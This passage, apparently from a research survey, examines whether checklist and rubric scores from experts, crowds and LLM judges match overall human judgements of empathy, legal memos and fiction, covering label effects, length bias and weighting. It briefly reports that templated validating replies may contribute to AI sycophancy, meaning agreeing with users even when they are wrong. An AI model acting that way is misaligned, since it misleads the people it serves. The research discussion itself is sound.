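Across all 21 components, the median κ was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and the LLM. The higher figure doesn't mean the LLM is a better judge than an expert, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the middle of three expert scores, which is steadier than one expert's score. The LLM was weak at detecting when a reply dismissed someone's feelings, which may be the most harmful fault on the list.

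Kumar and colleagues attribute the low agreement on the Empathetic Dialogues framework partly to its treating empathy as a single construct, but the results for individual questions give this limited support. Experts agreed about as well on its single empathy question as on EPITOME's emotional reactions component, and better than on EPITOME's interpretations component. The Empathetic Dialogues average was low partly because of a question about fluency, which had a κ of 0.28. The LLM, however, matched the experts better on all three EPITOME components than on the single empathy question.

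Separate components can also turn out to measure the same thing. The Perceived Empathy framework asks whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen, along with three other questions. To check for overlap, the researchers calculated each component's variance inflation factor:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

Eight of the nine components had a variance inflation factor above 10, which means the other components predicted more than 90% of the variation in each. Adding nine such scores gives almost the same result as asking one of the questions nine times.

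Crowd workers agreed poorly with the experts. The median κ was 0.33 in the paper's main results but 0.20 in its discussion. The crowd also gave higher average scores than the experts did on 18 of the 21 components. When a supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts called it dismissive. One crowd worker agreed, but others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged elaboration or showed understanding.

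The experts are not clearly the better standard, however. The people who had asked for support also rated the replies on six components, and their ratings agreed more with the crowd's (median κ of 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the crowd and the support seekers may have been generous out of politeness, which would inflate their agreement. Even so, experts can agree with one another about a component without capturing what the person felt, much as the trained observers of medical students did.

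### When the label changes and the words do not

Several experiments have kept the text the same and changed only who readers believe wrote it. Ruben and colleagues did this with the Ayers replies, telling some readers that a physician had written the reply and others that a chatbot had. The table gives the average empathy ratings out of 5.

| Actual author | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
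|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot label lowered the rating by 0.35 for ChatGPT's replies and 0.25 for the physicians', while the ratings of the two sets of replies differed by about 1 point under either label. The researchers kept only the 1,454 of 2,484 recruits who passed their checks, one of which was remembering the label, so the label's effect could be weaker among people who pay less attention.

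In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 350 readers saw medical advice under each of three labels: "human", "AI" and "human + AI". Readers rated the advice labelled "human" as more empathic than the advice labelled "AI", by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and rated the advice labelled "human + AI" no higher than the advice labelled "AI". The label made no difference to how easy readers found the advice to understand.

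In an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), as summarised by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, people generally felt more heard after a reply written by AI than after one written by a human, but they felt less heard if they believed an AI had written it. When the replies were labelled accurately, people felt equally heard after either kind. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' own experiments, AI replies were still rated higher when labelled, perhaps because the participants were onlookers rather than the people receiving support. Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite Rubin and colleagues (2025) for the label effect.

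Suspecting that AI helped write a reply can lower a reader's rating of its empathy. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports a study in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly labelled each one "human" or "AI". Readers rated the replies labelled "human" as more empathetic, but gave them lower ratings the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit them.

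No score based on the text alone can account for these differences. At best, it would predict 3.475 for both ChatGPT averages in the table and 2.455 for both physician averages, which would still account for about 92% of the variation among the four.

Ruben and colleagues also found no significant interaction between label and author, so the label lowered ratings of both kinds of reply by about the same amount. If that holds for individual replies, a text-based score could still rank a chatbot's replies correctly for users who all know they are talking to a chatbot. But a developer could not use the score to predict how much empathy those users will perceive, or whether they would rather hear from a person.

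Readers who mark down a reply because it is labelled as a chatbot's aren't necessarily wrong. "I'm so sorry" expresses a feeling, and someone who believes that a chatbot has no feelings has a reason to discount it. As with sincerity, the wording alone can't show whether a reply is empathetic.

### Replies that follow a template

Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for a pattern in the replies that readers liked. They sorted supportive phrases into ten "tactics", including paraphrasing, validation, advice and self-disclosure, and gave each tactic a letter. A reply that paraphrases the person's problem, validates the feeling and then gives advice becomes the string PVA. They then searched for a template that matched as many strings as possible.

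The researchers found a template that opens with paraphrasing and validation in any order, sometimes with an expression of sympathy. Blocks of advice, information and more paraphrasing then alternate with blocks of reassurance and encouragement. The template matched 83% to 90% of each model's replies but 40% of the replies by people with psychology degrees. When the researchers tested it on new replies to 1,000 other Reddit posts, it matched 60% to 83% of the replies from three newer models and 6.4% of the replies by Reddit users.

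The template is fairly loose. Tactics can repeat and swap places within each block, so two replies that match it may share little wording. The models also referred to the details of each post. All six models are now old, and later ones may vary more. The researchers suggest that the template helps explain the high ratings, but they don't claim it is the most effective way to reply.

*HEART*, a 2026 benchmark of emotional support, similarly suggests that LLMs' steady politeness and fluency may come across as empathy because their replies avoid the bluntness and fatigue that sometimes show up in human ones. The LLMs relied heavily on a few of 15 support strategies, while humans used a more balanced mix.

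A template like this suits a checklist because a grader can tick off each block. But a reply gets credit for validation even if the person's view of events doesn't deserve support. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that a model that responds the same way in every situation must be ignoring something about each one, and that this may contribute to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

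Scoring replies one at a time misses repetition between them. Suppose Ruth and her brother each receive a warm message about their father's death, then find that both messages contain the same sentences in the same order. Each message might deserve full marks on its own, and averaging the two scores would not show how alike the messages are. Overall ratings have the same weakness if each reader sees only one reply, as in the study by Ruben and colleagues.

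*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that a tactic used in one message appears again in the supporter's next message. It was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for three LLMs. A model that nearly always gives advice will repeat it often by chance, so the researchers also checked how often a tactic appeared when the previous message had not used it. The LLMs were much more likely to use a tactic if their previous message had used it, while for humans the previous message made little difference.

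People were less willing to return to supporters who repeated themselves more (ρ = −0.29), though the correlation is modest and does not prove that repetition was the reason. BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, did not capture this pattern. It was 0.87 for consecutive human messages and 0.86 for consecutive model messages.

The researchers then had an LLM judge score messages on the six Lend an Ear components and averaged the scores, after reversing those for the three undesirable components. The human supporters scored 2.90 out of 5, and a small model with a simple prompt scored 3.60. The humans' messages averaged 21 words and the model's 70, so the model had far more room to include every component.

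When the researchers trained that model with a reward for the quality of each reply, its score rose to 4.42, but its repetition rate also rose, from 0.51 to 0.65. The judge could read the earlier messages in the conversation, but none of the six components covered repetition. A slightly larger model scored 4.62 with the quality reward alone and 4.67 when the researchers added a reward for using different tactics from the previous message. With the added reward, its repetition rate was 0.42 instead of 0.67. The models continued recorded conversations between humans, so the experiment does not show whether the variety would last when a model's own replies affect what the other person says next.

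## Whether summed checklist scores agree with overall human judgements of AI responses

Empathy is only one of the qualities people want in an AI response, and developers usually need a score for the whole response, whether it is a legal memo, a recommendation letter or advice about working from home. Researchers often test such scores by comparing an LLM judge's checklist marks with a person's marks on the same checklist. This shows whether the judge marks accurately, but not whether the total reflects the response's overall quality. A physician and an LLM judge could agree on every criterion in HealthBench, and the total could still differ from the physician's own opinion of the reply. To test the total, researchers need to compare it with an overall judgement that someone made without adding up marks.

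### The early checklist methods

The first checklist methods for LLM judges seemed promising. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes three from 2024. CheckEval splits a quality such as the fluency of a summary into hand-written yes-or-no questions and scores the share answered "yes". InfoBench scores instruction-following the same way, with questions such as whether a recommendation letter is around 250 words long. TICK has an LLM write a new checklist for each task, and its developers found that these checklists brought LLM judges closer to human ratings.

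Checklists suit instruction-following because the user has already listed most of the requirements. Furuhashi and colleagues asked whether checklists help more generally. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways, and eight LLMs, including GPT-4o, acted as judges. Each judge answered the checklist items and then gave an overall verdict, so the study tested checklists as preparation for an overall rating, not as scores to be summed. Each judge also assessed every case ten times without a checklist. In the selective version, the judge used the checklist only where those ten verdicts varied too much.

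When the judges chose the better of two responses, selective use of checklists significantly improved accuracy in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. When they scored single responses from 1 to 5, it made no significant difference in any of the 48. For six of the eight judges, using no checklist gave the worst results when choosing between two responses.

The human ratings may explain part of the contrast. People agreed on more than 90% of the paired choices, but the experts' scores on the 1–5 scale correlated with each other at only 0.353 on the easier instructions and 0.519 on the harder ones. It is hard for a checklist score to agree closely with ratings that differ so much among themselves.

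The researchers also removed checklist items one at a time to see which ones pulled a small judge model away from the human scores. In the checklists that lowered agreement with the 1–5 human ratings, about 41% of the items had this effect, though it was usually slight. Yet more than 85% of the harmful items they sampled from both datasets seemed reasonable when they read them. They suspect that the human ratings were inconsistent. Another possibility is that the judge gave sound items too much weight.

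### Checklists and overall scores on the same responses

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used InfoBench to compare checklist scores with overall scores in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. Three experts had given each of 250 responses an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered the yes-or-no checklist questions about it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 then did both tasks. The table gives Kendall's τ between pairs of scores.

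| Scores compared | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall score and experts' overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Judge's checklist and experts' checklist, one question per request | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Judge's checklist and experts' checklist, all questions in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Judge's checklist total and experts' overall score, one question per request | 0.474 | 0.421 |
| Judge's checklist total and experts' overall score, all questions in one request | 0.340 | 0.183 |

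Most of the drop from 0.536 to 0.167 comes from putting all the checklist questions in one request, which led the judges to answer "yes" far too often. When each question had its own request, GPT-4o's agreement rose to 0.464, which is still no better than its agreement on the overall score.

The experts' checklist totals correlated with their own overall scores at τ = 0.534. A halo effect should have raised this figure, since the same people gave both scores. Even so, GPT-4o's single overall score agreed with the experts' overall scores just as closely as the experts' checklist totals did. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the share of "yes" answers is a poor total score because it gives every requirement the same weight.

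They also tested the two judges on school essays, which people had graded both as wholes and by component. On one essay task, the overall rubric was complicated and markers had to weigh several things at once. GPT-4o's overall grades on that task had a τ of 0.437 with the human grades, and its component grades agreed slightly better on four of the five components (0.439 to 0.464). Adding sample essays and background, and asking about one component at a time, raised all five to between 0.472 and 0.554. On two tasks with simpler rubrics, GPT-4o's overall grades usually agreed better with the human grades than its component grades did, and this was still true for five of the eight components after these changes.

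A model that matches a person's grades on word choice may still not match that person's overall grades. Huynh and colleagues compared component grades with overall grades without choosing weights for the components. They counted one essay as better than another only if it was at least as good on every component and better on at least one, a rule called Pareto dominance. On the complicated task, GPT-4o's component grades combined in this way had a τ of only 0.279 with the human overall grades, or 0.401 after the changes.

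Under this rule, an essay that wins clearly on four components and loses narrowly on the fifth does not count as better. The judge's grades were also decimals, so a difference of 0.01 could block the comparison. The components caused another problem on this task, which a different combining rule could not have fixed. One of them was conventions, such as spelling and grammar, but the people who gave the overall grades had instructions to ignore such errors.

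GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced them. Current judges probably make fewer marking errors, but a stronger judge does not improve the checklist's weights or remove an item that the overall raters were told to ignore.

### Lawyers' choices against rubric totals

In *JudgmentBench*, the largest test with recent models, Yang and colleagues had the same group of lawyers compare documents directly and score them on rubrics. The 30 tasks came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal software company. One task was to write an email advising a client on what it could not do between signing and closing a deal, and another was to redraft a warrant clause in the client's favour. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, including penalties for faults such as invented facts.

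Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every document. For each task, the researchers asked it for work that was excellent, good or intermediate in six respects: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. The researchers kept the differences small so that choosing directly between documents would not be trivial. GPT-5.4 picked the excellent document over the good one only 69% of the time.

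The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years' experience. On each task, a lawyer either scored three documents on the rubric or chose the better document in each of the three possible pairs, but never both, so a lawyer's opinion of a document could not affect both kinds of result. The lawyers made 1,539 rubric assessments and 1,530 choices. A typical rubric assessment took 4.7 minutes and a typical choice took 1.9 minutes.

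The researchers checked whether each task's pooled results ranked the quality levels in the intended order. The table shows the share of the 30 tasks in which they did.

| Levels compared | Direct choices | Rubric totals |
|---|---|---|
| Good and intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Excellent and good | 83% | 53% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 97% | 57% |

With only 30 tasks, none of the rubric figures is distinguishable from chance. Pooling improved the direct choices far more than the rubric totals. If 17 lawyers each independently favour the intended document 66.9% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, whereas each comparison of rubric totals was right only 54.2% of the time.

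The rubric totals were compared with the order the researchers intended, not with an overall human rating. But the lawyers' pooled choices closely matched that order (mean ρ of 0.908, against 0.150 for rubric totals), so totals that failed to match it also failed to match the lawyers' collective preferences.

### How much of the advantage is length

The excellent documents were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. In 99.3% of the pairs, the document intended to be better was also longer, so always picking the longer one would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers' choices did.

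To test this, Yang and colleagues had Opus 4.6 rewrite the weaker document in some pairs so that it was longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 new choices. The excellent document won 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but only 43.7% once it was the shorter one.

The researchers then split the original advantage into a part due to length, L, and a remainder, Q:

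win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 points. Q is 7.0 points, so length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points, or about 66%. This estimate is rough because there were so few lawyers, and the remainder could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57% of the advantage.

The calculation also assumes that rewriting changed only the length. A longer version may contain useful analysis that the shorter one lacked, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer it. The original choices give some reason to think that the lawyers were not just responding to length. The win rate was 64.0% for the pairs closest in length and 65.7% for those furthest apart, so the preference hardly grew with the difference in length. But the lawyers may have preferred the longer document regardless of how much longer it was.

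On this model, the excellent document would win about 57% of the time if both documents were the same length. That is close to the 54.2% for rubric totals, so much of the gap between the two methods could be due to length. The comparison is inexact, because the length test left out one of the three pairs of levels and nobody repeated the rubric scoring on the rewritten documents.

Lawyers with 4 to 7 years in practice chose the intended document 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, or their idea of an excellent memo may differ from the one in the model's instructions. In either case, the intended order is an imperfect standard of legal quality.

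### Whether the rubrics were at fault

The poor result for these 30 rubrics does not show that all rubrics perform poorly. Agreement between the lawyers who used them was only moderate, at 0.442, on the 206 occasions when more than one lawyer scored the same document on the rubric. The criteria also seldom distinguished between quality levels. On individual criteria, the excellent document got a higher mark than the intermediate one in 14.1% of comparisons and a lower mark in 10.5%, and the rest were ties.

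The criteria were still relevant, however. The researchers examined five of the rubrics, with 84 items in all, and found that 80% of the items corresponded to one of the six qualities they had varied. Most of these items were about completeness. A rubric can more easily check whether a memo mentions each relevant clause than whether its judgement is sound, and Opus 4.6 may well have mentioned the main clauses even when asked for intermediate work. A rubric with more items on judgement and nuance might have done better, but those items would be closer to holistic ratings.

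The way the researchers produced the documents may also favour direct choices, because all six qualities varied together and a reader could notice the difference in almost any part of a document. Real memos are often thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow. The researchers tested mixed documents like these with GPT-5.4 as the judge and found a similar gap: the intended document won 58% of direct choices and 45% of comparisons by rubric. They did not repeat this test with lawyers.

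The gap between direct choice and rubric scoring persisted with newer LLM judges. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended document 89.0% of the time, but its rubric totals favoured that document only 46.5% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 82.0% and 53.3%. All eight LLMs tested did better with direct choices than with rubrics. The high scores for direct choice need the same caution about length as the lawyers' scores.

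### When LLM judges agree with one another

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result for summed checklists. Three LLM judges ranked 16 models on a test built from 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges gave each reply one overall score, all three agreed on the positions of only about 7 models. When they answered yes-or-no items and the researchers added up the results, all three produced the same ranking. The researchers had removed about a third of the items, including those that every model met and those that none did. Without this step, the two judges who differed most still agreed on 14 of the 16 positions.

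The three judges' identical rankings matter to a developer who wants to change judges without changing the ranking. They do not show that the ranking is right, because the study included no human ratings, and three judges who counted the words in each reply would also produce identical rankings. The company that built the test also entered two of its own models and used one of them as a judge.

The results are also totals over about 1,000 conversations, so mistakes about individual replies can cancel out. After the removals, the three judges gave the same answer to about 84% of items, so they could still differ noticeably on a single reply.

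Malaquias Junior and colleagues also report that removing items increased the average gap between neighbouring models by 47%. Most of this increase comes from dividing by fewer items. An item that every model meets does not change the difference between two models' totals, but it does increase the number those totals are divided by. Cutting the list from 12,920 items to 8,408 would widen every gap by 54% if none of the deleted items had separated any models. The filtered scores are easier to read, but the wider gaps do not mean that the judges have become better at telling the models apart.

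### The limit that noisy ratings set

As with the formality ratings, a score's expected correlation with human ratings can be no higher than the square root of those ratings' reliability. If 0.353 is the typical correlation between two of the experts whose scores Furuhashi and colleagues used for the easier instructions, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three experts a reliability of 0.62. Even a perfect judge would then reach a correlation of only about 0.79 with that average. On the harder instructions, the same calculation gives a maximum correlation of 0.87.

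Huynh and colleagues sorted the InfoBench responses by how far the three experts agreed. As expected, GPT-4o's overall scores correlated less strongly with the experts' average when the experts disagreed more, with a τ of 0.792 where all three had given the same score, 0.559 where two had, and 0.220 where all three differed. Part of the drop occurs because three different scores on a five-point scale must average between 2 and 4, which leaves smaller differences between those responses for any judge to detect.

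If 70% of lawyers prefer memo A to memo B, the best a score can do on that pair is rank A higher, which will match a randomly chosen lawyer 70% of the time. In *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's choice between two quality levels matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, but two lawyers taken at random agreed only 55.3% of the time. That is close to the 55.7% expected if each lawyer independently favoured the document intended to be better with a probability of 66.9% (0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557).

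A checklist that matched individual lawyers 64% of the time would therefore agree with them nearly as often as a vote of their colleagues does. But noise does not explain the rubric totals' poor results in that study, because the direct choices were also noisy and still gave a clear order after pooling.

### Sorting the causes of disagreement

When a checklist total and an overall judgement disagree by more than noise would explain, the remedy depends on the cause. One cause is that the checklist has no item for the response's flaw. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking, which is unrelated to tone. LLM judges had to decide whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. Answers that left out some of the reference counted as partly supported.

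Some judges split the answer into claims and checked each against the reference. Others split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered them. A third group made one overall judgement, using a rubric that mentioned completeness. The table gives their accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers.

| Judge | Splits the answer | Judges overall | Splits the reference |
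|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

Half of the answers contained only half of the correct information. A judge that splits such an answer into claims can find them all true and miss the omission, whereas the list made from the reference has an item for each missing fact. Splitting the answer did better on questions about common misconceptions, where the fault was a false claim. It also beat the overall judgement when Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by a looser standard, under which omissions mattered less. The right list therefore depends on what the overall label is meant to measure.

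A total can also go wrong because **the weights are wrong**, even if the items and the marks are sound. In *JudgmentBench*, penalties cancelled out merits in GPT-5.4's rubric scores. Positive points rose with the intended quality of the document, from 9.4 for intermediate to 9.9 for good and 10.3 for excellent, but penalties also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, which put the excellent documents last, perhaps because longer documents contain more to object to. Ignoring the penalties raised the share of tasks in which excellent beat intermediate from 37% to 83%. It made little difference to the lawyers' scores, so GPT-5.4 may also have been applying the penalties too freely.

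Developers can learn weights from choices instead of guessing them. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyLens*, do this for AI-written surveys of research literature, with separate weights for each academic discipline. They use a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which a survey's strength depends on the weighted sum of its scores:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Here d is the weighted sum for A minus the weighted sum for B. If two criteria have weights of 3 and 1, and survey A scores 1.0 and 0.4 on them while survey B scores 0.6 and 1.0, then d is 3.4 − 2.8, or 0.6, and the model gives A a 65% chance of being preferred. A program searches for the weights that best fit the recorded choices. Guo and colleagues do not allow negative weights, which meets Dawes's condition that a higher score on an item never counts against a response. Their choices came from an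 LLM, Gemini 3 Pro, so the weights reflect that model's preferences. They also compared the results with the judgements of 30 experts.

Sometimes no fixed weight would be right, because the items affect one another. Suppose a tenant asks for a polite letter to her landlord in Spanish, and the response is a polite, well-organised letter in English. It might meet five of six items, but she cannot send it. A larger weight on the language item would help here, but it would also give too much credit to a rude, muddled letter in Spanish. A developer can check for this by testing whether meeting an item raises the overall rating by the same amount whatever the other marks are. If it does not, requiring every item, or making one item a prerequisite for the others, may work better than a sum.

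Disagreement may also come from errors in marking. The InfoBench experiment produced too many "yes" answers, and asking each question separately removed much of the excess. To check for marking errors, people can mark the same items. If their totals are much closer to the overall ratings than the LLM judge's totals, the LLM judge was the problem. If not, the fault is probably in the list or the combining rule, although human markers also make mistakes.

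Finally, the overall judgement may follow **surface features** that have little to do with quality. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the choices of the lawyers and of GPT-5.4-mini from seven such features, including word count, average sentence length, readability scores and the number of headings and list items. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini. Matching documents for length and layout before asking for an overall judgement would reduce this influence. Otherwise, a developer who adjusts a checklist until it agrees with the ratings may end up rewarding length.

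## Judging fiction and creative writing by criteria

People argue most strongly that quality belongs to the work as a whole when the work is fiction. A legal memo must cover certain clauses, but a short story can omit almost anything on a checklist and still succeed. The Consensual Assessment Technique, a method from creativity research, fits this view because experts in a field rate works without set criteria, and their collective judgement is the measure. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) tried to turn that kind of expert judgement into a checklist.

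### Fourteen yes-or-no tests

The Torrance Test of Creative Writing consists of 14 yes-or-no questions, and a story's score is the number that an expert answers "yes". No question depends on the answer to another. The test is based on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which assess how people come up with ideas under four headings: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Eight writers and writing teachers suggested ways to judge a story under each heading. The researchers sorted the 126 suggestions into 14 groups and took one question from each.

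A program could not answer these questions by counting. One is whether the ending feels "natural and earned", and another is whether the story has turns that are "both surprising and appropriate". A third is whether the parts form "a unified, engaging, and satisfying whole". This is Beardsley's canon of unity, and it comes close to an overall rating. By Sibley's standard, answering nearly all of them requires taste. The test therefore replaces one holistic rating with 14 narrower ones.

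To try it out, the researchers took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and had three LLMs write a story from a one-sentence summary of each. The first drafts were too short, so the researchers had the models expand them until the lengths nearly matched. This removes the advantage that longer documents had with the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. Ten other experts, including literary agents and professors of creative writing, judged the stories. Three of them read each group of four without knowing who had written which, answered the 14 questions about each story, and then ranked the four by preference.

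The table shows how often stories passed some of the tests. The last column gives Fleiss' κ, a version of kappa for more than two graders.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has more than one level of meaning | 2.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 88.9% | 0.66 |
| Gives the reader an original idea | 0% | 19.4% | 11.1% | 75.0% | 0.66 |
| Ending feels earned | 8.3% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 91.7% | 0.48 |
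| Characters are developed | 8.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 61.1% | 0.31 |
| Parts form a unified whole | 22.2% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 91.7% | 0.27 |
| Average of all 14 | 8.7% | 27.9% | 30.0% | 84.7% | 0.41 |

Experts agreed well about subtext, though it seems one of the hardest things to pin down, and poorly about unity. This is partly because κ, the measure of agreement, tends to be higher when the works differ sharply, and almost every *New Yorker* story had subtext while almost no LLM story did.

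Experts agreed more on the number of tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69, than on individual tests. This is weaker evidence that the tests are additive than Chakrabarty and colleagues take it to be, because totals tend to be more consistent than their parts when separate errors partly cancel out. The wide gap between the professionals and the LLMs of 2023 also raises the correlation. On average, the four kinds of story in the table passed 1.2, 3.9, 4.2 and 11.9 tests. If the experts agreed only on which kind a story was, and their counts varied around these averages with a standard deviation of about 2.7, the counts would still correlate at 0.69. Tests that separate Annie Ernaux's stories from GPT-3.5's may therefore not distinguish between two good stories.

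The experts' preferences mostly matched the counts. They ranked the *New Yorker* story first in 89% of the 36 rankings. Claude's stories passed only 0.3 more tests than GPT-4's on average, but the experts were almost twice as likely to rank Claude's second. The experts had just answered all 14 questions about the stories they were ranking, so the halo effect could have raised the agreement between counts and rankings, whether their answers influenced their rankings or their overall impressions influenced their answers.

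As a definition of a creative story, the list fails half of Sadler's test. Professional stories passed only about 12 of the 14 questions on average, and no question had a 100% pass rate. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept this and say that no single question is essential.

### LLM judges of stories

Chakrabarty and colleagues also had three LLMs answer the 14 questions, and the LLMs' answers had almost no correlation with the experts'. Later LLM judges have done better on some of the questions. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a benchmark for creativity in several fields, uses only the questions on which the experts' κ was at least 0.4 and an LLM judge passed the Alternative Annotator Test, which checks statistically whether a model can stand in for a human annotator. The judge saw one passing and one failing example for each question.

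Based on the published agreement figures, at most six of the 14 questions meet the first condition. These include all three questions about originality but none about coherence, pacing or character development. As with empathy, dropping the questions experts disagree on makes the score more reliable but narrower, so a muddled story with a fresh idea can score very well.

LLM judges often agree with one another much more closely than people do. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), three LLMs rated 431 stories for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness, with intraclass correlations of 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.43 to 0.71 for non-expert readers. As with the judges in *Prosa*, this agreement does not show that the LLMs' ratings are right.

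### The argument from interaction

Zou and Xu (2026) argue in *Creative Quality Alignment* that no set of separate scores can capture literary quality, however good the judges are. In their account, a character's psychology shapes the logic of events, that logic limits the tone, and the tone shapes the theme. A weighted sum of scores leaves out these interactions, whatever the weights. Zou and Xu make the same argument in *QUIET* (2026), so the two papers are not independent support for it.

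The argument is sound as far as it goes, and an invented case shows how bad the damage can be. Suppose four versions of a story differ only in the narrator's state of mind and the tone of the prose, and readers rate them from 1 to 10:

| Narrator | Flat tone | Heated tone |
|---|---|---|
| Numb with grief | 8 | 4 |
| Furious | 4 | 8 |

The average score is 6 for each tone and each narrator. The best additive model therefore gives neither feature any points and predicts 6 for every version, so it explains none of the variation. Adding up points worked far better for the shop's apologies, where admitting fault always helped at least a little. Here a flat tone helps one story and harms the other, so Dawes's condition doesn't hold.

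But one item, "the tone suits the narrator", would explain all the variation. To mark it, a grader has to understand both the narrator and the tone, which readers ordinarily do. Several of the Torrance questions work this way, such as the one about turns that are both surprising and appropriate. Interaction is therefore a strong objection to adding up plain features, but a much weaker one when the items are judgements that already take the rest of the story into account.

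Some interactions would still be missed, and 48 stories are too few to estimate them all, as with the politeness markers. Only data can show how much the missed interactions matter in real fiction.

### A failed tree of criteria

Zou and Xu's most direct evidence is their own failed attempt to score writing by criteria. Early in their project, they designed a tree of criteria with six main dimensions, each divided into two or three parts, some of which were divided again. Annotators had to score every creative decision in a text along the branches. They often judged that a paragraph did not work as a whole but could not trace the problem to any one branch. When they had to choose one, the scores misrepresented their judgment.

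Zou and Xu say the tree failed because annotators had to report on every dimension each time, and that a list of only three would have failed for the same reason. This matches what Sadler heard from essay markers. But Zou and Xu give no figures for the failure, such as how many annotators took part, how much they disagreed, or how the tree's totals compared with overall ratings. A tree with fewer branches, or one with room for an overall verdict, might have worked, but they do not report trying either.

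The researchers then switched to learning from experts directly. In recorded conversations, a questioner asked an expert why a creative choice worked and kept probing until the expert had no real reasons left. The researchers used about 100 of the resulting explanations to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and measured how strongly it favoured the better of two options at a given point in a story. Its average preference over 20 pairs rose from 14.4 to 23.9 on their scale, while 20 factual pairs showed no gain.

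This is thin support. Zou and Xu tested the model at seven stages of training and reported the best result, which had a p-value of 0.041. Only one other stage had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, at 0.049, and choosing the best of seven makes a lucky result more likely than the p-value indicates. When they gave the model the openings of 20 published literary passages, training lowered the probability it assigned to what the writers wrote next. Zou and Xu think training narrowed the model's output in general.

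The experiment also has no human ratings and no comparison with a model trained on criteria, so it cannot show that explanations of whole judgements work better. Zou and Xu declined to test whether all three kinds of knowledge they describe are necessary, because they argue that separating them would repeat the mistake of the rubric. Their theory is hard to check because it rules out such tests in advance.

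### A story with blanks

*QUIET* tests how well models write. The model fills 36 blanks in a Chinese mystery story, and its early choices limit the later ones. If the narrator's brain disorder is an inability to tell men from women, for example, the narrator's job and the object he always carries have to fit. The blanks form seven groups, and each group's score is

score = constraints met × (1 + surprise)

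Both quantities range from 0 to 1. An answer that ignores the story's requirements scores 0 however surprising it is, an ordinary answer that meets them scores about 1, and a surprising answer that meets them can score up to 2. Because the score is a product, surprise counts only to the extent that the answer meets the requirements, which would not be true of a weighted sum.

However, "constraints met" is an average of marks on separate requirements, and the final score adds up the seven groups. Three LLM judges marked the requirements, and their agreement was only 0.27 on Krippendorff's α, another measure on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. To improve agreement, Zou and Xu plan to use examples marked by people and 56 yes-or-no items, 37 of them compulsory. They defend the items by distinguishing criteria used to measure finished work from criteria used to guide or train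 a writer. The distinction is fair, but in drawing it they concede that criteria can be useful for judging stories, which their argument seemed to deny.

"Surprise" measures how far an answer is from the average of the 12 models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest and weakest, ranked second, probably because it wrote differently from the newer models and not because it was more inventive.

Before designing the scoring, the team gave the story to 135 literary enthusiasts. A hundred gave up partway, and some said their earlier choices had left them no way to continue. This is good evidence that decisions in a story constrain one another, but it does not show that readers misjudge a finished story when they mark it item by item. Nobody scored the enthusiasts' answers on the same scale, so the *QUIET* scores have not been checked against human readers either.

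### Criteria written for each request

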